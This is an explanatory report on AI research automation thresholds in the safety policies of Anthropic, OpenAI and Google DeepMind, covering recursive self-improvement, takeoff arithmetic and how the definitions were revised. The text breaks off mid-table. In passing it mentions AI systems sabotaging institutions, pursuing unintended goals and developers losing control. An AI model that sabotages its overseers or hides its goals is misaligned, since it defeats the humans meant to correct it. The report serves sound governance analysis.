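# AI Research Automation Thresholds as Warnings of Rapid Takeoff

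## What these thresholds are and what they are meant to warn of

A research automation threshold is a level of AI research ability, or of AI-driven acceleration, at which an AI developer says stronger safety measures are due. Anthropic added one to its safety policy in October 2024, and OpenAI added an "AI self-improvement" category to its safety framework six months later. Both companies wanted to mark the point where AI starts to speed up its own development sharply. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this finding on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on anything it had observed in current models.

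### The work of building a model

AI research and development (AI R&D) means inventing, building, training and testing AI models, including the engineering this takes. For example, a researcher might suspect that a model would learn faster if its training text came in a different order. The researcher designs an experiment, and an engineer writes the code. The team trains two small models, one on each ordering, and someone keeps the runs from crashing. If the gain looks real, the team uses the new ordering in the next full training run, the long and expensive computation that produces a new model. People then test that model to learn what it can do and whether it behaves in ways they don't want.

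*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides AI research between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, try to explain unexpected results and decide which ideas get computing time. Research engineers write and debug the code, monitor the experiments, assemble datasets and build the simulated environments used to train models.

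AI already helps at each stage, though unevenly, and the most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Coding is furthest along. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Claude also helps keep training running. In one case, tens of thousands of training jobs started failing after an ordinary software upgrade. An engineer gave the problem to Claude, which traced the failures to one obscure debugging setting in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that this would normally take two to three days.

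At every model release, Anthropic repeats a test of how well Claude does experiments with a fixed goal. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The 52-fold speed-up is partly due to inefficiencies in the starting code, so it does not mean that real training runs are now 52 times faster. The results are useful for comparing the models with each other and with the human.

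Ideas are harder to score. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured as the share of the gap closed between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for roughly $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

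In the spring of 2026, AI models' weakest research skill was judging what to try next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path, and asked various Claude models to suggest a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the human's 64% of the time. For 127 other moments, when the human had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

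Toner and colleagues describe how developers now also use language models on a huge scale to filter training data and grade answers, tasks that used to require a person.

### From help to a feedback loop

If a model makes its developers faster, the next model arrives sooner, and if that one is better at research, the developers get faster again. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. The 52-times test illustrates one step of it on a small scale. A model that speeds up training code lets its developers run more experiments on the same chips, and some of those experiments improve the next model. Anthropic uses the term more narrowly, for a system that designs and develops its own successor with no human involvement, and wrote in June that it had not reached that point. The broader sense is more useful for thinking about warnings, because the loop could speed up a great deal while people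 are still involved.

In 1964 the computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first smarter-than-human machine would set off an "intelligence explosion", with machines designing ever better machines. At the Georgetown workshop in July 2025, some participants saw the beginnings of this loop in the way AI companies now work. Others thought it was more like the move from machine code to modern programming languages, which also helped programmers build better tools but didn't lead to an explosion.

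Much of this disagreement is about bottlenecks. If AI makes four fifths of the work in a 100-day project ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the project takes 28 days, with 8 for the accelerated part and 20 for the rest. That is a speed-up of about 3.6 times, and even infinitely fast AI on the same four fifths could not raise it above 5. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into such a bottleneck, since Claude produces code faster than people can review it.

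This calculation assumes that the slow part of the work remains a fifth of the total. If each new model takes over some of that part, the ceiling rises with every generation. How far it rises depends on which of the remaining tasks better models can do. They can probably review code. They might also be able to exercise research judgement; the 64% figure is some evidence for this, though the 20% figure is a reason not to read too much into it. The supply of chips and electricity is a different kind of limit, because a more capable model cannot simply generate more of either.

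If the bottlenecks give way, the result could be a rapid takeoff, in which the loop compresses years of AI progress, at the earlier pace, into months or less. Three years' worth of improvement in six months would count. In November, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the present acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. That conclusion depends mostly on whether the acceleration compounds, and forecasters disagree widely about whether it will.

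### Why developers singled out AI research

Most thresholds in developers' safety policies describe a harm. Anthropic's threshold for biological weapons, for instance, concerns models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use one. A research automation threshold is unusual because it describes a capability that is harmless in itself, such as writing excellent training code.

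Anthropic's original reason was the pace of AI progress. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) warned that such a model could bring "rapid and unpredictable advances in AI capabilities and associated risks". *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* said the extra safeguards were meant to keep development from outpacing the company's ability to address new risks. Anthropic also thought that the ability to automate AI R&D might be an early sign of the ability to automate research in other fields.

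The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, argues more broadly that AI R&D alone could accelerate progress until every other threat on Anthropic's list develops "very quickly". Those threats include chemical and biological weapons, and AI systems that sabotage the institutions relying on them. Anthropic is also worried about energy, robotics and weapons research, but it tests for AI R&D because this field probably suits current models best and is easier to assess.

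The argument is stronger than it may look, because safety work is scheduled by calendar time rather than by how far AI has advanced. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, its public assessment of the catastrophic risks of its models, every three to six months. If AI progress doubles in speed, six months between reports will bring as much progress as a year did before. Anthropic also promises extra analyses when a model is significantly more capable than those it has already covered. This helps, but somebody still has to do those analyses in less time.

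This rests on the idea of a foreseeable period, the time during which developers' threat models (their accounts of who or what could cause harm, and how) and their tests still predict what hazards the next models will pose. For example, in a June evaluation, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The tests alone could not support this judgment, so METR relied partly on the model's results fitting the trend set by earlier models. A rapid takeoff would break that trend and make this reasoning unreliable.

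OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives similar reasons. It warns that a hard-to-track acceleration could leave the company's oversight practices unable to identify new risks, including the risk of losing control of the AI system itself. Toner and colleagues add that, whatever the speed, people see and understand less of the research as AI takes over more of it, so they are less likely to notice if a system has picked up goals that nobody intended. Workshop participants also considered a case in which the acceleration happens secretly inside a company, and outsiders learn of it only when the resulting systems start to act in the world.

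### How the warning is supposed to work

Developers have mostly attached these thresholds to if-then commitments, which are promises to take a set action if a set condition is found to hold. Anthropic (2026) describes the original design of its policy in these terms in its February post on version 3.0. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises that if a model becomes capable of recursive self-improvement, the company will "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

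Nobody can directly measure the start of a rapid takeoff, so developers base the "if" on a proxy, something measurable that stands in for it. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic chose software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that could not do a wide range of these on its own surely could not automate AI research, so failing them was enough to show that it had not reached the threshold. Passing them was not enough to show that a model had reached it, and Anthropic planned further tests for any model that passed.

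Proxies can also be leading indicators, which appear before the event they warn of, or lagging indicators, which appear only once it is under way. OpenAI has one of each for its highest level of self-improvement. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a generation of model improvement arriving in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), with that rate continuing for several months. A company that waits three months to confirm this rate will have gone through about three generations of models before it declares that the level has been reached. But the lagging indicator provides firmer evidence, since an agent can look superhuman in tests and still fail to speed up a real laboratory.

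Lead time is the time between a developer finding that a model has crossed a threshold and the arrival of the danger the threshold warns of. If the developer finds the crossing in January and the first really dangerous model arrives in September, the lead time is eight months. Whether that is enough depends on how long the necessary work takes, and it is not enough if protecting the model from theft by a hostile state takes eighteen months. OpenAI set a lower self-improvement level partly so that large investments in security and safety research would be well advanced before models reached the higher one.

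### How a threshold can fail

Such a threshold can be judged on whether the developer declares it crossed while people can still foresee the hazards of the next models, and on what developers and governments must then do. It can fail because the developer declares it crossed too late, declares it crossed when it has not been, or does not recognise that a model has crossed it. It also fails if the declaration does not require anyone to act.

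Detecting these increases late is already a problem. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's share-offering documents, says the company admitted in its early November filing that it had in the past failed to notice large increases in its research speed in time, and that it may notice future ones only after they have happened. Yet Anthropic is among the organisations best placed to see such an increase, because its own staff are the ones working faster.

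A threshold can also be set too low. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required stronger safeguards for models that reached a certain level of autonomous replication, roughly the ability to copy themselves and keep running without human help. A year later Anthropic concluded that this level did not call for those safeguards and made it a checkpoint that prompts more testing. If a model had reached the original threshold, it would have set off a false alarm. False alarms cost money and give developers a respectable reason to move the next threshold. Outsiders then have trouble telling whether a developer moved it because it was wrong or because it was inconvenient.

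As models improve, it gets harder to tell whether they have crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling this out for its own threshold was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are consistent, since an early warning should come while the risk is still low.

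Outsiders have even less evidence. METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and AP (2026) took from it the headline finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

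Finally, a developer can correctly declare on time that it has crossed its threshold, and carry on as before. Anthropic's current policy sets out what the whole industry should do at the threshold, but the company says it cannot commit to following those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It promises to delay development only in particular circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI preferred this candour to promises that a company would not keep, but they worried that other developers would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

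## Writing the threshold: the definitions in use and how they have changed

When a developer announces that it has crossed its threshold, what that means depends on how it worded the threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains two tests, and meeting either one crosses the threshold. OpenAI has two levels for self-improvement, High and Critical, with two ways to reach Critical. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) has separate levels for automation and acceleration.

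| Developer | Test or level | What has to be true | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replacement | Its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers, at a cost within a factor of five | Its own research staff |
| Anthropic | Acceleration | It observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation, with further acceleration likely | Both the rate it would expect without significant AI help and the fastest extended rate it saw without such help |
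| OpenAI | High | The model has the same impact as giving every researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Its own researchers in 2024 |
| OpenAI | Critical, leading indicator | A research-scientist agent is superhuman | Human research scientists |
| OpenAI | Critical, lagging indicator | A generation of model improvement takes a fifth of the time, and this continues for several months | Equivalent progress in 2024 |
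| Google DeepMind | Automation | The model can fully automate the work of any Google team that works on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost | Google's research teams |
| Google DeepMind | Acceleration | Developers have used the model to speed up AI development, and AI progress has become substantially faster | Historical rates |

A company could meet some of these thresholds long before others, because giving every researcher a good assistant is a much smaller change than replacing all the researchers.

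### Anthropic: replace the staff or double the pace

Anthropic's replacement test is met when the company concludes that its models could do everything its research scientists and research engineers do. It can reach that conclusion without laying anyone off or trying to run a laboratory without people. A model that wrote flawless code but chose poor experiments would fail the test, and choosing what to try next was still the models' weakest research skill this spring.

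The models also have to do the work at "competitive costs", which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. If the research staff cost $1 billion a year, AI systems that could do the same work for up to $5 billion would count. Some margin above equal cost is sensible, because running costs fall. If they halve twice, a $4 billion bill becomes $1 billion, and a company that had waited for equal cost would have lost the time this took.

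The acceleration test has three parts. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the earlier rate. It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more chips or a general rise in productivity. And the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues. Because expecting the doubling is enough, Anthropic can declare the threshold crossed before the doubling shows up in any finished model, and its November declaration rested partly on expectations.

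Anthropic gives an example to clarify "double", which is easy to misread. Progress in the example is measured in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods. In an ordinary year, developers might train with 3 times as much computation while better methods make each unit go 3 times as far, a 9-fold gain in effective compute. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years of progress into one. Because the gains multiply, that year's gain is 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

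On Anthropic's figures, doubling the overall pace of progress means tripling the pace of research progress if the supply of chips grows no faster than before. If computation still grows 3-fold in the year, better methods have to supply the remaining 81 ÷ 3 = 27-fold in the example, where they used to supply 3-fold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, this is three ordinary years of progress in methods in one year.

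Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the pace of progress. A company could therefore have much faster researchers and still be a long way from meeting Anthropic's acceleration test. If, for illustration, the pace of progress in methods grew with the square root of research effort, researchers who got twice as much done would speed it up by about 1.4 times. The year's total gain would then be roughly 14-fold, which is above 9 but far below 81. To triple the pace of progress in methods, they would have to get nine times as much done. Nobody knows the real relationship, and a more favourable one would bring the threshold closer.

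Anthropic uses effective compute only as an illustration. The policy refers to "aggregate capabilities", which does not specify a measure, and two reasonable measures could give different answers about whether the rate has doubled.

### OpenAI: an assistant for everyone, or five times the speed

OpenAI rates a model High if it helps a laboratory as much as hiring one capable mid-career engineer for each researcher would, compared with 2024. The laboratory would get more done, but people would still choose the problems and interpret the results. Researchers in 2026 already work with AI agents all day. The definition uses 2024 as the baseline because measuring each new model against the previous year's tools would show a series of modest gains and might never show the whole change.

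The analogy includes no numerical threshold. Such an assistant would help some researchers a lot, but it would do little for those who mostly wait for large experiments to finish. OpenAI therefore has to estimate what the hypothetical assistants would have achieved before it can judge whether a model has matched them.

OpenAI defines Critical as the level at which a model can recursively improve itself, which it equates with "fully automated AI R&D". The lagging indicator for this level is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to its o3 model, made faster than usual. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies an ordinary pace of about twenty weeks.

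A company could meet this indicator, a fivefold speed-up, with people still doing essential work, although its research would be close to fully automated. By Amdahl's law, discussed in the previous section, research would go exactly five times as fast if AI did four fifths of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed. Because real AI would take some time to do its share, people would have to do less than a fifth of the work or work faster than before.

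An online critique, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, objects that OpenAI has not defined a "generational improvement", explained how to establish that two improvements are equivalent, or said how long "several months" is. The wording lets OpenAI read "several months" as either three months or seven. At five times the 2024 pace, three months would bring as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace. Seven months would bring as much as 35, which is close to the three years of progress that the critique estimates could accumulate before the indicator takes effect.

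The critique also contrasts OpenAI's factor of five with Anthropic's factor of two. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because the companies apply these factors to different baselines. Anthropic doubles the higher of two rates, while OpenAI multiplies its 2024 pace by five. The thresholds would require the same speed only if Anthropic's baseline were two and a half times OpenAI's 2024 pace. OpenAI also waits several months for confirmation, whereas Anthropic can act on an expectation, so OpenAI's lagging indicator will be met later than Anthropic's threshold unless the baselines are very far apart.

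OpenAI needs a test for what counts as a "superhuman" research agent. It might argue that such an agent is a leading indicator too, since it would trigger the Critical level without any waiting. The contents of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published with its November models, include headings for tests of Critical biological and cybersecurity capabilities. The self-improvement headings cover tests of High and additional assessments, but not tests of Critical. This is a strange gap, because OpenAI has promised to halt development at that level.

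The critique instead proposes halting when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, with an independent body measuring it. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. This definition gives a number and is clearer than the vague one it would replace, but it is hard to test. Measuring it would require tasks of about that length, and in June METR could not establish an upper limit for Claude Mythos 5 with its existing hard tasks.

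OpenAI sets formal thresholds for a risk only if, among other conditions, it can build tests that closely follow the potential for harm. Yet one reason it gave for tracking self-improvement was that a rapid acceleration would be "hard-to-track". These can both be true if a model's research ability is easier to measure than the pace of a whole laboratory. That would be a good reason to put more work into measuring research ability, the leading indicator, than into measuring the laboratory's pace, the lagging one.

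These definitions may soon change. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise its framework to cover safeguards across both training and deployment. It was still using the self-improvement levels in November. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a separate document that covers risks as Californian and European law define them.

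### Google DeepMind and the others

Google DeepMind's automation level resembles Anthropic's replacement test, but it requires AI systems to cost roughly the same as staff, while Anthropic accepts systems that cost several times as much. The word "any" in Google DeepMind's definition is ambiguous, because it could mean that the model must be able to replace every team or only one. Under the looser reading, a model could reach the level by automating a small team with unusually routine work. The stricter reading is more natural, but the difference is big enough that the company should specify which it means.

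Its acceleration level uses the word "substantially" instead of a number. This avoids an arbitrary choice between two and five, but it also means that outsiders cannot tell in advance what would count. The level is met only after people have used the model and progress has sped up as a result, so it can only confirm an acceleration that has already begun. Any earlier warning has to come from the automation level.

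Two of four other large developers included a threshold covering AI research in their 2025 frameworks. Amazon's covers models that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models. Microsoft tracks AI research as one kind of expert work under "advanced autonomy", not as a separate category. Meta's February 2025 framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, and xAI's August 2025 framework covered malicious use and loss of control. Neither set a threshold for AI research. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares such documents, cautions that each policy reflects its own approach to managing risk. For research automation, the approaches range from detailed tests to no threshold.

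### What a drafter has to decide

Some of these differences are accidents of wording, but others come from real choices, and each choice has a cost.

The threshold can refer to a model's abilities or to the effects of using it. A developer can test abilities before using a model, but good results may not carry over to a laboratory where experiments have to wait for chips. Observing the effects resolves this uncertainty, but only after people have used the model for some time.

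Effects also depend as much on the company as on the model. The same model might speed up research at a laboratory with plenty of spare chips but not at one with none. A company can therefore use a threshold defined by effects to assess its own situation, but crossing that threshold is not a fixed property of the model. A government that wanted one rule for every laboratory using a particular model would have to define the threshold by ability or measure each laboratory separately.

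A threshold can be defined as a level of capability or a rate of progress. OpenAI's mid-career assistant is a level, and once one model has reached it, later models will normally be above it too. A rate can fall again. If the pace of AI progress doubles for eight months and then returns to normal, it is unclear whether the company is still over the threshold and whether it may relax its safeguards. OpenAI deals with this by requiring the higher speed to last several months, which delays the warning. Anthropic instead requires a judgement that the trend is likely to lead to more acceleration, so its rule depends on a forecast. Despite these problems, a rate is much closer than a level to the underlying concern, because a rapid takeoff is by definition a matter of speed.

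A rate also needs a baseline, and the previous year's pace is a bad one. If AI progress were 1.5 times as fast each year as the year before, a company that always compared with the previous year would never observe a doubling, even though progress would be about five times as fast after four years. OpenAI avoids this problem by using 2024 as its baseline, and Anthropic by using rates of progress without significant AI help. METR found in October that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, but because that is a comparison with the previous year, it does not by itself settle whether Anthropic's acceleration test is met.

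Comparing the present pace with what it would have been without AI has a different problem, which is that nobody can observe the pace without AI. Researchers have to estimate it, and the longer they work with AI, the less they know about how they would manage without it. The pace in a past period is easier to measure, but it gradually stops being a fair comparison as companies hire more people and buy more chips.

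Whether a threshold should include a cost limit depends on who might pay for the AI. A system that matches a top researcher but costs a hundred times as much will hardly speed up a company, because the company could afford only a few copies. This is the argument for a limit like Anthropic's. But a government racing another government, or a company that expects to win a market, may care more about time than money. AI that cost eight times the wage bill would fail Anthropic's replacement test, yet such a buyer could still find it worth the price. Anthropic's acceleration test has no cost limit, so it would cover this case if the spending did speed up research. OpenAI sets no cost limit for either of its levels.

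Finally, a drafter has to decide whether the cause of an acceleration matters. It should not matter if the worry is that safety work cannot keep up, because tests that take three months are just as late whether automated research or a new data centre brought the next model forward. The reason to single out automation is that each speed-up can lead to another, while a new data centre speeds up progress once. Anthropic requires only a plausible link to automation, which is sensible because the link is hard to prove, but it sets a higher standard for the prediction that the acceleration will grow.

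### Five wordings in 21 months

Anthropic has changed most of these choices over time. Its 2023 policy had no threshold for AI research and relied on one for autonomous replication instead. Anthropic later explained that it wanted some threshold in place while it came to better understand the threats. In October 2024 it reduced autonomous replication from a threshold to a checkpoint and added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development.

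OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Its "Model Autonomy" category had covered self-improvement, replication and the ability to carry out long tasks alone. OpenAI gave self-improvement its own category and thresholds, and moved the other two to a list of risks that need more research. It explained that self-improvement poses a distinct risk and needs different tests. Two competitors reached the same view within six months, which suggests that the old focus on replication was a poor guide to this danger, though OpenAI had read Anthropic's policy and cites it.

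The October 2024 policy also required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from the threshold, instead of running tests specified in advance. Anthropic argued that fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the threshold itself. The change makes sense for a fast-moving technology, but it gave more weight to the company's own judgement.

In March 2025 Anthropic divided its research threshold in two. A model would reach the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the upper level if it could dramatically accelerate effective scaling, meaning the growth of effective compute. This was the clearest arrangement Anthropic has had for giving a warning in stages, because a company could notice that a model can automate junior researchers' work some time before overall progress speeds up.

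Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced both levels with a single threshold in February 2026, after eleven months in use. The new threshold would be crossed once the company judged that a model could produce, in one year, as much AI progress as two years brought at the 2018–2024 pace. This defined the threshold by the ability of one model, expressed as a rate of progress relative to a fixed period.

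Readers soon pointed out that this had two meanings. A model might double the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and the arithmetic above shows that the second is much easier. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from 2 April, specified the pace of capabilities. It also introduced the replacement test, let Anthropic act on an expected doubling, and added the conditions about cause and further acceleration. It replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI help. Anthropic described the update as mostly clarification but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the research threshold.

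The new baseline created a puzzle, because progress can be double the baseline without having sped up. Suppose ideas are getting harder to find and chips harder to buy, so that without AI, progress would have slowed to half its old speed. If AI exactly makes up the difference, progress continues at its old speed, which is twice what it would have been without AI.

In July, Anthropic decided that this does not count. It argued that if other factors keep slowing progress by as much as AI speeds it up, there could be a strong case for expecting the trend to continue rather than accelerate. It therefore also required progress to be double the fastest rate it had seen over at least three generations of models without significant AI help. It added that the threshold was supposed to mark the point where recursive self-improvement takes off, and that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

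A hypothetical example shows how much the baseline matters. Suppose a company now gains 10 points a year on some index of AI capability. It averaged 8 points a year from 2018 to 2024, its fastest sustained pace without AI help was also 10, and without AI it would now gain only 5.

| Version | Rate that has to double | Points a year needed | Does a pace of 10 qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Average for 2018–2024 (8) | 16 | No |
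| April 2026 | Expected rate without AI (5) | 10 | Yes |
| July 2026 | Also the fastest extended rate without AI (10) | 20 | No |

The same company, with the same models, meets the requirement for speed in April and fails it in February and July.

The July rule fits the purpose of the threshold fairly well, because developers can still predict what the next models will do while progress stays on its old trend, even if AI is now doing half the work. But AI's contribution can grow quickly while total progress holds steady. In the example, AI contributes 5 of the 10 points. If its contribution doubles and the other 5 points hold steady, the pace rises to 15, and if it doubles again, to 25. The company passes the July line of 20 only during the second doubling, when AI is already doing most of the work. Anthropic's argument depends on the slowdown elsewhere continuing to cancel out AI's growing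 share, and a large new supply of chips could end that slowdown quickly.

### Learning or retreat

These revisions can be seen as a company learning to define something that nobody had defined before. Anthropic published a reason for each one, and several of the reasons are good. Replication was a poor stand-in for research ability. The February wording was ambiguous, and outside readers found the problem. The April wording did not handle the steady-pace case, which was a real puzzle. Not all the changes made the threshold harder to cross. In April Anthropic added a second way to cross it and allowed itself to rely on expectations, and both changes make an earlier declaration possible.

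A less charitable reader would point to the timing. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4, the level for automating entry-level research, but that it was getting harder to rule that level out. Two weeks later, the rewritten policy no longer contained that level. In July, Anthropic raised the required speed. It also began to require a trend that "seems likely to" lead to greater acceleration, rather than one that "could lead to" it, which makes any crossing harder to establish. Anthropic's explanation mainly covers the steady-pace case and gives no separate reason for this change in wording.

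There are older examples too. After its first year with a policy, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It said the extra days had made the tests better, and it extended the interval to six months. It also disclosed that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the safety margin the policy required, a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the models it tested and the danger level. The new policy dropped the fixed buffer, and Anthropic said its methods could not support confident predictions about it. In March 2025 the company gave up a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Anthropic's explanations for the late tests and the buffer are believable, but in each case it relaxed a rule after having trouble with it.

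Four months after making its threshold harder to cross, Anthropic announced that it had crossed it. This counts against the idea that the company was simply trying to avoid the threshold, since it could have used the stricter wording to delay the announcement, especially while it was selling shares. By then, the February rewrite had also separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, so crossing the threshold committed the company to less than it once would have.

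The loss of the entry-level threshold is harder to defend than the changes to the baseline. That threshold, AI R&D-4, would have required Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Some of that protection survives. Anthropic had already promised to write sabotage reports on all models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, and the February policy has a separate threshold for AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings. But the earlier signal about research is gone, because a company can work on sabotage risk for years without having to announce that its models can do a junior researcher's job.

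The changes have made Anthropic's definition describe a takeoff better but give less early warning of one. The definition now requires automation to double the rate of progress, with further acceleration likely, which excludes many false alarms. But a process that meets these conditions is already well under way, so the warning will come late unless Anthropic makes good use of its freedom to act on expectations. The company seems aware of this. In every version of the policy from February to July, it remarks that it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards. As of version 3.4, it had not added one for AI research.

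## Setting the threshold early enough: how much warning it can give

A company that finds its pace of progress has doubled needs to know how long it has before the pace doubles again. In three years, it can redesign its tests, improve its security and publish several Risk Reports. In four months, it may still be working on the first report. The time available depends on whether the acceleration compounds, so that each gain in speed brings the next one sooner.

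### What decides whether acceleration compounds

The feedback loop speeds up AI research, but ideas also get harder to find. Researchers make the easy improvements to a training method first, and each further improvement takes more work than the last.

Forethought's *Will AI R and D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, weighs these two forces against each other. They compare how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort, measured by the number of human researchers, has grown. They find that software has probably improved faster.

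If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes 1.4 times as much research as the one before, it will take 0.7 times as long, and progress will speed up. If each takes four times as much research, it will take twice as long, and progress will slow down even though AI does everything. The break-even point is a factor of two. Eth and Davidson think the real factor is probably lower, in which case the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce dramatically more advanced ones within months.

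One weakness of this comparison is that the number of chips available for experiments grew many times over along with the number of researchers. Some of the improvement may have come from running more experiments. If so, adding AI researchers without adding chips would achieve less than the history suggests. Eth and Davidson themselves treat fixed computing power as one of two major obstacles.

How much a shortage of chips slows research depends on how far extra labour can make up for it. A laboratory that can run 100 experiments a week still can't run 1,000 with ten times the labour, but it can choose its 100 more carefully, make each one smaller and stop the failures sooner. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and experiment chips matter equally and more of one can always partly replace the other. This gives the square-root relationship used as an illustration in the previous section.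 In a stricter model, extra labour stops speeding up research once every experiment is well chosen.

Cotra also points out that faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster. Before AI contributed much, companies compensated by hiring people and buying chips. The human workforce still grows at roughly its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep rising to hold the pace at double. Researcher uplift is how many times faster people would have to work without AI to match what they do with it. Cotra estimates that doubling the pace would have taken an uplift of 4 to 9 times at the start, and that sustaining it now takes about 10. A doubled pace can therefore fall back if new models stop becoming more useful to researchers.

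In November, *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) reassessed three stages of the feedback loop using the evidence from Anthropic. In the first, more capable models supply more research labour, and Davidson now thinks this link is much stronger than before. In the second, the extra labour has to increase total research effort despite the limited supply of chips. Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed without faster growth in training computation, which is evidence against the most extreme view, that extra labour barely helps. It does not test the more moderate view that chips will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. The third stage is how much progress the total effort produces, and Davidson raised this estimate slightly.

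The evidence for the second stage has a gap because chips for experiments are budgeted separately from training computation. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that METR did not rule out faster growth in experiment computation, and argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would be foolish not to give them more chips. If Anthropic did so, its doubled pace is weaker evidence of what labour can achieve alone. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but it was not confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Davidson concludes that the loop "could still go either way".

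### From double to quadruple

A simple calculation shows how much time is at stake. Suppose that the pace doubles with every d years' worth of progress, counted at the old pace. After p years' worth of progress, a starting pace of v1 has become v1 × 2^(p/d). Each small step takes less time than the one before it, and adding up those times gives the time to get from pace v1 to pace v2:

(d / ln 2) × (1/v1 − 1/v2) years, where ln 2 is about 0.69.

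If d is 1, going from twice the old pace to four times takes 1.44 × (0.5 − 0.25) = 0.36 years, or about 4.3 months. That fits a rough check: the company has to make one year's worth of progress while its pace rises from 2 to 4 times the old one, so it must need between three and six months. The next doubling takes about 2.2 months, because the company makes the same amount of progress twice as fast.

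With d fixed, all the later doublings together take as long as the one that has just finished. A company with d = 1 takes 8.7 months to double its old pace, and in the formula its pace then grows without limit over the next 8.7 months. In reality, something would slow this growth first, such as the supply of chips or how much the software can still be improved. But a company that has just doubled its pace can use the time this took as a rough upper estimate of how long it has left if nothing slows it down.

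Bottlenecks might make progress harder as the pace rises, so that d doubles with every doubling of the pace and each doubling takes the same time. Or, as in Amdahl's law, part of the work, say a fifth, could stay at its old speed forever. Even if the other four fifths doubles in speed with each year's worth of overall progress, it has to go from about 2.7 to 16 times its old speed to raise the overall pace from 2 to 4 times its old level. The overall pace can never exceed 5 times that level.

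| Assumption | From 2x to 4x | From 4x to 8x | Pace six months after reaching 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
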